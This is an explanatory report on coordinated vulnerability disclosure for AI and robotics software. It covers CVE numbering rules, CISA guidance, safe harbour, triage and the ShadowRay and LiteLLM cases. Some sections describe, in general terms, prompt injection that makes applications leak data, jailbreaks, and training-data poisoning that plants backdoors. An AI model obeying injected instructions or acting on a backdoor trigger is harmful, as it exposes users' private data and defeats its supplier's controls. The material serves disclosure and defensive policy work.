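# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI and robotics software: deadlines, CVE identifiers and US federal reporting channels

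## What coordinated disclosure is and who takes part

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of telling a software supplier privately about a security flaw, giving it time to produce a fix, and then making the flaw public. It began with ordinary computer programs and now extends to anything that runs on software, including chatbots, coding agents and robots. Much of the common vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions: what should I do about what I know, and who else needs to know what, and when? Everyone involved keeps asking these questions until there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to know.

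A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to read what should be private (confidentiality), change what should stay as it is (integrity) or stop the product from working (availability). A calculator that rounds wrongly has a bug, but the bug is a vulnerability only if someone can use it to do one of those things. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern whether a flaw gets a public number, also include conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The supplier need not have written an implicit policy down, which leaves room for argument about whether a flaw qualifies.

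An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finders often write a harmless exploit, called a proof of concept, to show that the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Until a patch exists, the supplier may offer a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the supplier has had one day to fix it, though the term is also used loosely for any flaw that still lacks a patch. Even after a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack users who have not yet updated.

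### Roles and institutions

The finder discovers and reports the flaw, and may be a person, a company or the operator of an AI system. The supplier develops or maintains the product, and may be a company that sells robots or a volunteer who maintains an open-source library (code that anyone may read and reuse). Users run the product and have to install the fix. A coordinator is a third party that relays reports and settles timing between finders and suppliers.

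CERT/CC's list of roles is slightly longer. It separates the finder from the reporter who contacts the supplier, and it calls whoever installs the fix a deployer. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, note that one organisation often fills several of these roles. For example, a cloud company both makes and runs its service. A simple case with one finder and one supplier may need no coordinator. Their reasons for bringing one in are an inexperienced or overstretched reporter, a dispute between the parties, a flaw that affects many suppliers, and a threat to important infrastructure.

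In the United States, the main government coordinator is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA takes cases in industrial control systems, connected devices and medical devices as well as ordinary computing, and aims to publish at the same time as the supplier and the finder.

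CISA also pays for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which since 1999 has given publicly known vulnerabilities standard identifiers so that everyone can refer to the same flaw in the same way. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, operates the program under a federal contract. More than 530 bodies around the world, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign the identifiers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). The volume is growing. In *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, O'Flaherty (2026) reported more than 67,000 identifiers published by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year.

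The list has gaps. In August 2026, CISA told federal agencies that the list was incomplete and that they should fix unlisted flaws too, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A CVE number also doesn't mean that anyone coordinated the flaw's disclosure, because the CVE Program does not require its members to follow any particular disclosure policy.

### From discovery to installation

In a typical case, a researcher might discover that a library for loading AI models will run code hidden in a specially made model file. She writes up the flaw and reports it privately to the library's maintainers, or to a coordinator if she cannot reach them. The flaw is then under embargo, meaning that those who know of it keep it private.

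The maintainers now validate the report. They try to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is compared with their other work. This can take longer than an outsider would expect, since some reports leave out information a developer needs and others describe flaws the supplier already knows about. The maintainers then write a fix, which may be a smaller part of the job than testing it. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, then at the company, explained that security testing for simple kinds of flaw is typically very fast. The time needed to check that the update does not break other products varies more, and for Microsoft a test failure rate of even 1% could affect millions of customers. A careful supplier also lets the finder test the fix, because she knows the flaw best.

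Next, a numbering authority assigns a CVE identifier, ideally in time for the first public announcement. The maintainers publish an advisory that names the affected versions and the remedy, and the researcher may publish her own account. Some suppliers publish no advisory and include the repair in a routine update without mentioning it, which is known as a silent fix. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by CISA with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises against this practice. Users who do not know that an update closes a security hole have less reason to install it quickly.

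The last step is installation. In this example it happens in two stages because other products depend on the library. Each downstream supplier has to adopt the repaired version and release its own update before its users can install the fix. Real cases are often less orderly, because steps recur and each new supplier that receives the report may want to validate it again.

Two international standards describe how suppliers should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with outside parties, from receiving a report to publishing the advisory, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers the supplier's internal work to investigate the report and prepare a remedy. CERT/CC adapted its list of phases from the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 30111, adding some to match what its staff had seen in practice.

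### Silence, full disclosure and coordination

Nothing in the technology forces a finder to follow that sequence. She can also tell nobody, or tell everybody at once.

The argument for silence is that attackers cannot exploit flaws they do not know about. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press among suppliers' reasons for preferring it. Some suppliers impose silence through non-disclosure agreements. However, someone else may find the same flaw even if the original finder stays silent, and users who do not know about it cannot protect themselves. It is also hard to know how well silence works, because the flaws stay hidden. A supplier can also keep a flaw partly secret by fixing it and telling only its own customers. That can work for a product with few customers, but hardly for open-source software, whose maintainers seldom know who uses it.

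Publishing all the details of a vulnerability at once is called full disclosure. Its supporters say that users have a right to know what they are exposed to, so that they can switch the product off or buy a different one. They also say that full details let other researchers check the claim and, above all, that publicity puts pressure on a supplier that would otherwise do nothing. Some open-source projects choose to handle their own security problems in the open, so that more people review the flaw and test the proposed fix.

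The case against publishing a flaw's details is that attackers can read them too. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), citing ten years' experience, says the probability of exploitation "rises significantly" once details are public. The company gave no figures and, as a supplier, has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also conceded that very limited attacks might already be happening without its knowledge. Much of the dispute depends on this possibility, because secrecy mostly protects attackers if they already know about the flaw, while publication reveals it to them if they don't. The person who finds a flaw usually can't tell whether attackers already know about it.

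Coordination is a compromise between these positions. It gives the supplier time to act before the facts are made public. CERT/CC has long defended it by citing research that neither extreme is best for society. In 2017, its only source for this was a 2006 study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang of whether attacks become more frequent after disclosure. That is a narrower question than what is best for society, and the study is twenty years old. The case for coordination therefore rests more on reasoning and practitioners' experience than on measurement, and Householder and colleagues claim only that it is the best approach anyone has found so far.

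Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure". Most suppliers took this to mean that the finder would tell only the supplier until it issued a patch, which gave slow suppliers no reason to speed up. In 2010 Google's security staff complained that suppliers were using the principle to delay fixes "indefinitely, sometimes for years", while criminals found the same flaws with the same tools. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010) quoted the complaint and reported Google's view that critical flaws should stay private for no more than 60 days.

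Suppliers and finders disagreed about what "responsible" disclosure meant. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that suppliers called it irresponsible to publish a vulnerability before a patch was available, while finders called it irresponsible for suppliers to take so long to produce one. In July 2010 Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in its name for the practice. Moussouris credited the new term to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation and noted that the ISO standard's title had already dropped "responsible".

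Microsoft admitted that it had changed the name more than the practice. A finder could now go through a coordinator, or sell the flaw to a service that would pass it on to the supplier. If attacks began before a patch was ready, the finder and supplier would work together on early public advice about how to stay safe. Moussouris thought attacks were a fair trigger for this because many independent observers can see whether they are happening.

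Microsoft set no limit on how long a flaw could stay private, so finders set their own. The most prominent is the 90 days that Google Project Zero and Anthropic still allow as of December 2026, though shorter periods have already been announced. A deadline addresses Google's earlier complaint while still giving the supplier a head start, which is probably why many people who had favoured full disclosure came to support coordination with a deadline. Governments have since adopted coordinated disclosure too. For example, according to CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, the European Union's NIS2 directive gave member states until 17 October 2024 to publish a coordinated disclosure policy.

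### Where flaws sit in an AI-enabled product

A product that uses AI is mostly ordinary software, often written by several suppliers. A chatbot has the first four layers below, while a robot that connects to an online model may have all seven. The flaws listed are examples.

| Layer | What sits there | Example of a flaw and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The supplier's servers, which customers reach over the internet | A missing access check lets one customer read another's conversations |
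| Application around the model | The program that prepares the model's input, acts on its output and connects it to email, files and other tools | Prompt injection: text in a document makes the model follow an attacker's instructions and send out private data |
| Model files | The stored numbers that make up a trained model, with their settings | The file format can carry code, so opening a tampered file runs the attacker's program |
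| Libraries | Shared code for mathematics, networking or loading models | A memory error lets malformed input crash the program or take it over |
| Robot middleware | Software that carries messages between a robot's sensors, planning program and motors | The software accepts commands from any device on the network, so an outsider can move the robot |
| Robot controllers | Small computers that drive the motors, running built-in software called firmware | The controller accepts altered firmware, and safety limits stop working |
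| Radio links | Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and similar connections | Weak pairing lets someone nearby take over the connection |

A flaw in one software layer can cause harm that appears in another. For example, a robot may move dangerously because of an error in a library its manufacturer did not write. The report then has to reach both the library's maintainers and the manufacturer.

Users can replace what they installed themselves on the day a repaired version appears. This includes downloaded models, open-source libraries and applications that they run on their own machines, as well as middleware in robots they assembled. When a library or middleware is built into a finished product, the user has to wait for that product's supplier to pass the repair on.

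Only the supplier can patch a hosted service, and it can do so quickly for every customer at once, though CERT/CC notes that flaws in hosted services less often become public. Users can install new firmware on controllers and radio links, but only if the supplier releases it. Householder and colleagues warn that many such devices will not be patched quickly, if at all, and that some flaws can be fixed only by replacing the device.

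## Deciding whether an AI flaw is a vulnerability

A finder first has to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability, because that determines where to report it. A supplier's security team handles vulnerabilities and can arrange a CVE identifier, but it may close a complaint about a chatbot's offensive answers as out of scope, even if the complaint is justified. The supplier must make the same decision about every report, and the work is growing. When the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-assisted discovery in July, participants described more ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities and more reports that showed no security impact.

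### What the CVE rules count

The rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) add detail to the basic test of harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. These CVE Program rules matter most for AI:

- A flaw needs a security impact (rule 4.1.2), such as giving an attacker more access or making the product less available. A wrong answer is not enough.
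- Insecure default settings should usually count (4.1.3), especially if they allow direct exploitation or behave in ways users would not expect. A CNA may decide otherwise if the setting is widely known and consistently well documented.
- Getting past an inherently imperfect defence should usually not count (4.1.6). A spam filter, for example, will always miss some spam. The exceptions include a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific flaw in one product's version of it.
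- The type of technology must not be the only basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier (4.2.3). The rule names artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples.

A rewrite of the CNA rules that took effect in August 2024 introduced the ban on deciding based on the type of technology. The CVE Program wrote in its announcement that "nothing is automatically out of bounds".

If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree, but there is no corresponding rule for when a supplier denies it. A CNA that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign a CVE identifier, so that people have a name for the problem while they discuss it. A finder who is unsure can therefore report the flaw as a possible vulnerability. Explaining who the attacker would be and what they would gain will strengthen the report.

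### Six AI flaws

The table applies these rules to six kinds of AI flaw.

| Flaw | Likely answer | Who needs the report |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a model file runs code hidden in it | Vulnerability in the loading software | Maintainers of that software |
| Prompt injection makes an application leak private data | Vulnerability in the application | The application's supplier |
| A jailbreak gets a model to write forbidden text | Usually not a vulnerability | The model's supplier, through a safety channel if it has one |
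| Poisoned training data puts a backdoor in a released model | Possibly a vulnerability, at the CNA's discretion | The model's publisher and any site that hosts it |
| An altered image makes a classifier give the wrong label | Depends on what the product does with the label | The product's supplier |
| A model's output is biased against a group | Not a vulnerability, unless an attacker caused it | The product's supplier, as a safety or quality complaint |

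Unsafe loading of a model file is the clearest case, because whoever made the file can run a program on the computer that opens it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* accepts that a CVE identifier can apply here, although the company opposes them for models in general. Converting the model to a format that cannot carry code removes the danger, so NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the format or the loading software, not to the model's weights. Under the CVE rules, each product that uses the format unsafely gets its own identifier if there is a safe way to use it, and otherwise a single identifier covers them all.

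A prompt injection that makes an application send out private data harms confidentiality, just as an ordinary break-in would. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, has an entry for the mistake behind many of these flaws. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data so that the model cannot distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. Under its guidance, a different entry may fit better if the problem is a jailbreak, or if the product took text from a third party that it should not have trusted.

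In early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. One concerns Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service, where crafted content could run commands in a customer's online workspace if the agent was using certain models. Amazon listed Kiro Web as the affected product but didn't list any of the models. In another, users could make a chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. That flaw has a severity score of only 4.3 out of 10, and some CNAs might not have counted it as a vulnerability. A third record describes a flaw in an IBM operating system that appears unrelated to language models, so the CWE-1427 label is a poor basis for counting prompt injections.

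A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its supplier has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. The person who writes it usually gains no access to anyone else's data or machine. Refusal training and the filters around a model are also imperfect defences, so rule 4.1.6 likewise suggests that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability. The opposing argument is that a supplier's ban on certain output is a policy, so a jailbreak violates an "explicit or implicit security policy" under the CVE definition. Such a ban is arguably a policy about content rather than security, but that distinction is harder to defend when the forbidden output is working attack code.

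The answer changes if the jailbreak has a further effect. If the model can use tools, a jailbreak may give the attacker access to files or accounts, and a filter may fail because of a programming error that the supplier can correct. The CVE AI Working Group is developing guidance on such cases. According to the security company Zafran, the group suggested early on that a prompt injection should generally not receive an identifier if it merely gets past a detector, but could if it exposes personal data or hidden functions. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for its own products, and its policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

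Poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor, so that it works normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. The rules allow, but do not require, CNAs to treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to make it malicious. NVIDIA also makes an exception for poisoned models, because a poisoned model file is a specific object that people can track. It adds that checking where the data came from is often a better remedy. The general possibility of poisoning a model's training data is not a vulnerability in any particular model.

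An adversarial image contains changes, too small for a person to notice, that can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that handle such input badly, but a type of weakness becomes a vulnerability only in a product where someone can exploit it. A wrong label has no security impact in a program that sorts holiday photos, but the same kind of error in a face-recognition lock lets an intruder in. A CNA might still answer that face recognition is imperfect by nature, so the finder would need to show that the attack opens the lock far more often than chance errors do.

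Under rule 4.1.2, whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on the kind of harm it does, not the amount. A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men may affect thousands of people, and such bias can do more harm than many listed vulnerabilities. The flaw still doesn't count as a vulnerability, because no attacker gains anything and the tool's security is intact.

### Whether models should have identifiers at all

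NVIDIA argues more broadly that a CVE identifier should help users find and fix a particular flaw. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. For nearly all attacks on models, NVIDIA answers no to both. Attackers can extract training data from many models, or fool them with altered input, and assigning an identifier to each would only restate that models have these weaknesses. The company compares this to a database that carries out a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on.

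The comparison works well for prompt injection, where the application decides what the model can read and do, but less well as a general rule. An insecure default setting also behaves as designed, yet the CVE rules recommend counting it as a vulnerability. The rules also do not require a fix to exist before a CNA assigns an identifier, and they provide for a single identifier when a shared technology cannot be used securely. NVIDIA's two questions are therefore stricter than the rules. They are still a good guide to when an identifier would be useful, since a user who learns that a model is open to jailbreaks in general has no fix to install.

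### The working group's draft playbook

The CVE AI Working Group, which grew out of informal meetings, has been trying to settle such questions since 2024. The CVE Board (2024), which governs the program, discussed the group's first list of problems that August. Flaws in AI tools seemed straightforward, but it was less clear whether an AI product has a vulnerability if it gives poor answers, or if an organisation uses a model trained on medical data for business decisions and it performs badly. The group also asked how a record could state the affected version of an online service that changes every day.

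In January 2025 the group reported on a survey that had asked its members which specific cases should receive identifiers. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe "surprisingly mixed results". Since specialists in CVE assignment disagree about the same cases, a finder may see two suppliers treat similar reports differently.

The group then worked on a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. By October 2025 it had a draft, which it presented to the CVE Board (2025). The draft focuses on prompt injection and model files that run code when loaded, and is meant to clarify when such flaws should receive identifiers. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves, a view close to NVIDIA's. Board members wanted a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether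 to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

As of early December 2026, the playbook does not appear to have been published. It is also absent from the notes of the July 2026 forum, though that event was mainly about using AI to find flaws in other software. For now, CNAs have to rely on the general rules and their own judgment.

### How many AI flaws are in the CVE list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, measured how far the CVE list already covers AI. He built a system of AI agents in which some propose a classification and others criticise it. The system sorted about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on the behaviour of AI itself. It then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from the US National Institute of Standards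 and Technology.

| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records described ordinary software flaws, which fits the working group's view that most problems lie outside the model. Records of adversarial flaws became more common from 2024, but some of the institute's attack types were still underrepresented. Maugeri concludes that researchers should give more attention to those types and that records should contain more detail.

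The totals are sensitive to small errors. If the system wrongly marked one unrelated record in 200 as adversarial, it would add about 630 records, nearly as many as the whole group. The study also counts only flaws that received identifiers. Since the rules exclude most jailbreaks, their scarcity in the list is weak evidence of how common they are.

### ShadowRay: a disputed design choice

The company Anyscale maintains Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work across many computers. In late 2023 researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale quickly dealt with four but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, according to VentureBeat. Ray accepted jobs without checking who sent them, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run programs on the computers. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity score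 of 9.8 out of 10.

Anyscale called Ray's lack of authentication "a long-standing design decision" and did not consider it a bug, TechTarget reported. Ray is designed to run the code its users send. Its documentation tells users to keep it on a strictly controlled network, and the company held that isolating it was their responsibility. Anyscale still planned to add authentication in a later version as an extra layer of defence.

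Many users had not isolated Ray. In March 2024 the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw and had already compromised thousands of internet-accessible Ray servers. Attackers could also collect passwords and other credentials, according to SecurityWeek. Oligo called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability" because most tools that check software for known flaws did not report it while its record was disputed. As a result, many development teams did not know they were exposed. Oligo sells security products and benefits from attention to such cases, but Anyscale objected to calling the flaw a vulnerability, not to the account of how Ray behaved.

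A "disputed" tag means that someone disagrees with a CVE record. The record stays published and must include the reason for the dispute. Makers of scanning tools chose to leave disputed records out, which made a disagreement about definitions look like an absence of risk. Organisations can avoid this by checking whether their own tools show disputed records.

The current rules would not clearly settle the dispute. Ray's default allowed direct exploitation, so under rule 4.1.3 it should count as a vulnerability, but a CNA may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and well documented. Anyscale could point to its documentation, while Oligo could point to the thousands of users who apparently had not taken it in. The guidance was less developed when the dispute began. In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) still listed a proposed vote on identifiers for insecure defaults as a future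 topic.

Guidance for a CVE Program pilot would make such cases easier to reject. It advises against assigning an identifier when a product is exposed only in an unsupported installation, or when the exposure has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. The attacks on Ray happened in installations on the open internet, which were unsupported, so the guidance, read literally, would have kept the flaw off the CVE list.

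Anyscale has since changed the product but has kept its position. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can choose to require an access token. In October 2026 the record was still marked as disputed. A year earlier, the CVE Board had discussed how to handle permanent disputes. Some members suggested that a group with varied perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let users judge, which requires that users can see the record.

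### Reporting flaws that fall outside CVE

A finder may have no obvious place to report an AI flaw that is not a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for reports, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Companies that provide models were the most likely to mention them, while many that build applications on those models had generic policies. Policies most consistently accepted reports of flaws in AI systems (91%) and most often excluded problems with AI features (50%). They concentrated on technical flaws, whereas most of the real incidents the paper compared them with involved harmful content.

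Two proposals would give these other flaws a process of their own. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes extending the model card, a document in which a supplier describes a model's purpose and limits, to give finders a standard for judging flaws. An independent panel would settle disputes, the range of accepted flaws could grow as new problems emerged, and part of the checking would be automatic. This would help with biased output, for which the CVE rules provide no test. However, the supplier writes the model card and could leave out any promise it might not keep, so much would depend on the panel's independence.

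Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focus more on getting reports to everyone who needs them. They propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for researchers. Suppliers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and give researchers legal protection, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a finder who tells only one supplier leaves the rest unprepared.

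Many AI flaws have no patch, and participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) asked whether coordinated disclosure could work for such flaws. Suppliers can often reduce the harm without fixing the model, for example by limiting which files it can read, and a disclosure deadline ends the embargo whether or not a patch exists. A long embargo is harder to justify, though, because a supplier that cannot fix the flaw gains less from extra time.

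Another objection is that a wider process would overwhelm the people who read the reports. Participants in the July 2026 forum often named sorting and validating reports as their biggest burden, even under the existing rules. A separate channel would address NVIDIA's worry about diluting the CVE list by keeping complaints about bias or jailbreaks out of it, but someone would still have to read those complaints. A standard form might reduce that work, though it would not stop the polished reports of nonexistent flaws that AI tools can now produce.

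Some workshop participants also worried that the heavy publicity AI flaws attract may discourage companies from looking for them, particularly while there are no settled norms for handling them. Companies once had similar incentives with ordinary software, and norms developed gradually. This is a reason to agree on a process early, though suppliers may not adopt one voluntarily. Until they do, someone who finds a jailbreak or a biased model has to check each supplier's policy to see whether it accepts such reports.

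## Setting up to receive reports: the CISA guidance

The joint guide that CISA and its partner agencies published on 15 July 2026 explains how suppliers can set up a way to receive vulnerability reports and act on them. The agencies wrote it for software manufacturers and online service providers, and they accept that expectations differ for open-source maintainers.

The guide is advice and creates no new legal duty, as the trade publication TechInformed points out. However, a standing CISA directive requires US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most products with digital elements to have one from 11 December 2027.

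### Writing and publishing the policy

The supplier starts with a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), a public statement of how to report flaws, what testing is allowed and what happens after a report. Without one, people who cannot find where to report a flaw may turn to their own social networks and spread the news among people who cannot fix it, according to CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the directive for federal agencies. The policy should be open to everyone, whatever their age or nationality, although sanctions law may exclude some people.

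The agencies recommend allowing as wide a range of testing as possible. Attackers ignore limits such as a list of permitted network addresses, so a narrow scope mainly stops honest researchers from reporting flaws just outside it. The policy should still tell finders to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it. It should also forbid acts that could hurt customers, such as installing malware, copying or deleting data, flooding a service with traffic, or tricking staff. These rules can conflict with realistic testing. For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks other customers' conversations will probably have seen one. Anthropic deals with this by asking finders to report any accidental access and keep none of the data.

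The policy should also state the minimum a report must contain, such as a summary or a proof of concept. Otherwise staff may spend the first days asking which version the finder tested. Suppliers can ask for more, as the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot does in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026). It also asks whether the finder intends to publish and by what date, so it knows about any deadline from the start. The agencies suggest accepting anonymous reports.

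To help finders reach the policy, the agencies recommend a security.txt file, a short text file at a standard address on the supplier's website. An internet standard, RFC 9116, defines its format so that people and programs can read it. The file must give a contact and an expiry date, and it can link to the policy. Readers can tell from the expiry date when the details may be out of date. Without it, finders could keep sending reports for months to the mailbox of someone who has left the company.

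### Safe harbour and its limits

Testing someone else's system can break the law even if the researcher means well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, which can include the encryption on a robot's firmware. A safe harbour is a supplier's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy. Without one, cautious researchers may stay away, and the supplier may receive few reports without knowing why.

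In the guide's sample wording, the supplier treats good-faith research under the policy as authorised and agrees not to pursue or recommend legal action. If someone else sues the researcher, the supplier will make it known that it authorised the work. This matters because liability under the CFAA depends on whether access was authorised. The U.S. Department of Justice advises that clearly describing permitted conduct in a policy makes that conduct substantially less likely to violate the act.

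The sample does not mention the DMCA or the supplier's own terms of service, so a supplier may want to address both. The Nordic Institute, which develops data-exchange software for governments, does so in its *Safe Harbor*. It promises not to bring a claim for getting around technical controls and waives the parts of its usage policy that would interfere with security research.

A supplier can authorise access only to what it controls. A cloud company that hosts the product, or a customer whose data the finder sees, could still bring a claim, so someone who tests a robot connected to an online model may need permission from several companies. The supplier also cannot bind prosecutors. The Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases when the evidence shows good-faith research, but TechInformed notes that this is internal guidance and gives researchers no enforceable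 right. State and foreign authorities have their own laws.

HackerOne, which runs a platform for vulnerability reports, sets a higher standard than the guide's sample. It argues that a supplier should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. If the supplier and the researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should look to established practice.

### How AI companies treat outside testers

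People who test AI models are also bound by terms of service. A researcher checking whether a model will produce harmful output has to ask for it, which the terms may forbid, and the company can close her account without going to court. A study described by the Stanford institute HAI found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers keep flaws to themselves or tell only one of the affected companies, partly because they lack such protection.

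HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against testers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service and to support them against third-party claims, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The AI safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne switches on its ordinary security safe harbour for every new program, but a company has to choose the AI version. A company that hasn't done so can therefore protect someone who looks for a data leak in its chatbot but not someone who tests the same chatbot for jailbreaks.

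The largest developers also separate these kinds of report. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent or leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular types. People who test connections between OpenAI's agents and outside tools must follow the terms of the companies that run those tools.

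Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty and asks people to report them by email, but its bounty rules and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, give different addresses. The company has a separate form for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, if they draw out information about biological threats. By contrast, Transluce, which evaluates other companies' AI, treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities in its own *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and gives the developer advance notice of them.

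*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the advocacy project disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state bills it examined. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". Disclose.io worries that this could discourage researchers who use the same models for legitimate work.

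### Acknowledging and ranking a report

The supplier should acknowledge each report within a stated time, such as two to three business days. A finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether the supplier is working on the flaw or has lost the report, and may decide to publish. The agencies recommend keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them, underrate them or reveal them by accident.

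Dedicated staff then decide how urgent the flaw is. They should not assume that customers have followed the supplier's security advice, an assumption that proved wrong in the Ray case. The agencies suggest using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which turns answers to a few questions into a priority. CISA (2022) has its own version for organisations deciding how soon to fix flaws in the systems they run, while CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* is the version for suppliers deciding how soon to write a patch.

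One real example is LiteLLM, an AI gateway that connects an organisation's applications to language models from different companies and manages the credentials for those models. The CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026) record describes a flaw that let someone without an account read, and perhaps change, the gateway's database. The table applies the supplier's version of SSVC to this flaw at two moments, on the assumption that the report arrived before anyone had published or used an exploit.

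| Question | Possible answers | When the report arrives | Once attacks begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are attackers using the flaw? | None, public proof of concept, active | None | Active |
| How useful is it to them? | Laborious, efficient, super effective | Super effective | Super effective |
| How much control does it give? | Partial, total | Total | Total |
| Could it affect public safety? | Minimal, significant | Minimal | Minimal |
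| Resulting priority | Defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle, immediate | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

"Out-of-cycle" means that the supplier takes people off other projects and releases a security patch when it is ready. "Immediate" means that it uses all available resources to release one as quickly as possible. The urgency can change quickly. Attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its public disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026).

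In May 2026 CISA recorded that attackers were exploiting the flaw, that they could automate the attacks and that the attacks gave them total control. Some of the other answers require judgment. Usefulness depends partly on how valuable each affected system is to an attacker, and the table is based on the assumption that a gateway is valuable because of the credentials it manages. A triager who disagreed would rate the flaw only "efficient", which would make the priority "scheduled" at first and "out-of-cycle" once attacks began. Public safety also requires judgment. If the gateway served robots working near people, the answer could be "significant", and a public proof of concept would then be enough to make the priority "immediate".

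CERT/CC also lets teams assign different priorities to the same answers, depending on how much risk they accept. Two careful suppliers can therefore reach different decisions, but each can show the finder which answer led to its decision.

### Why the guide sets no deadline

SSVC priorities do not come with dates, and the guide sets no number of days for fixing or publishing a flaw. The agencies ask each supplier to put a time frame in its policy. This can be a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation. The supplier and the finder can then adjust it together, for example if a fix needs more testing.

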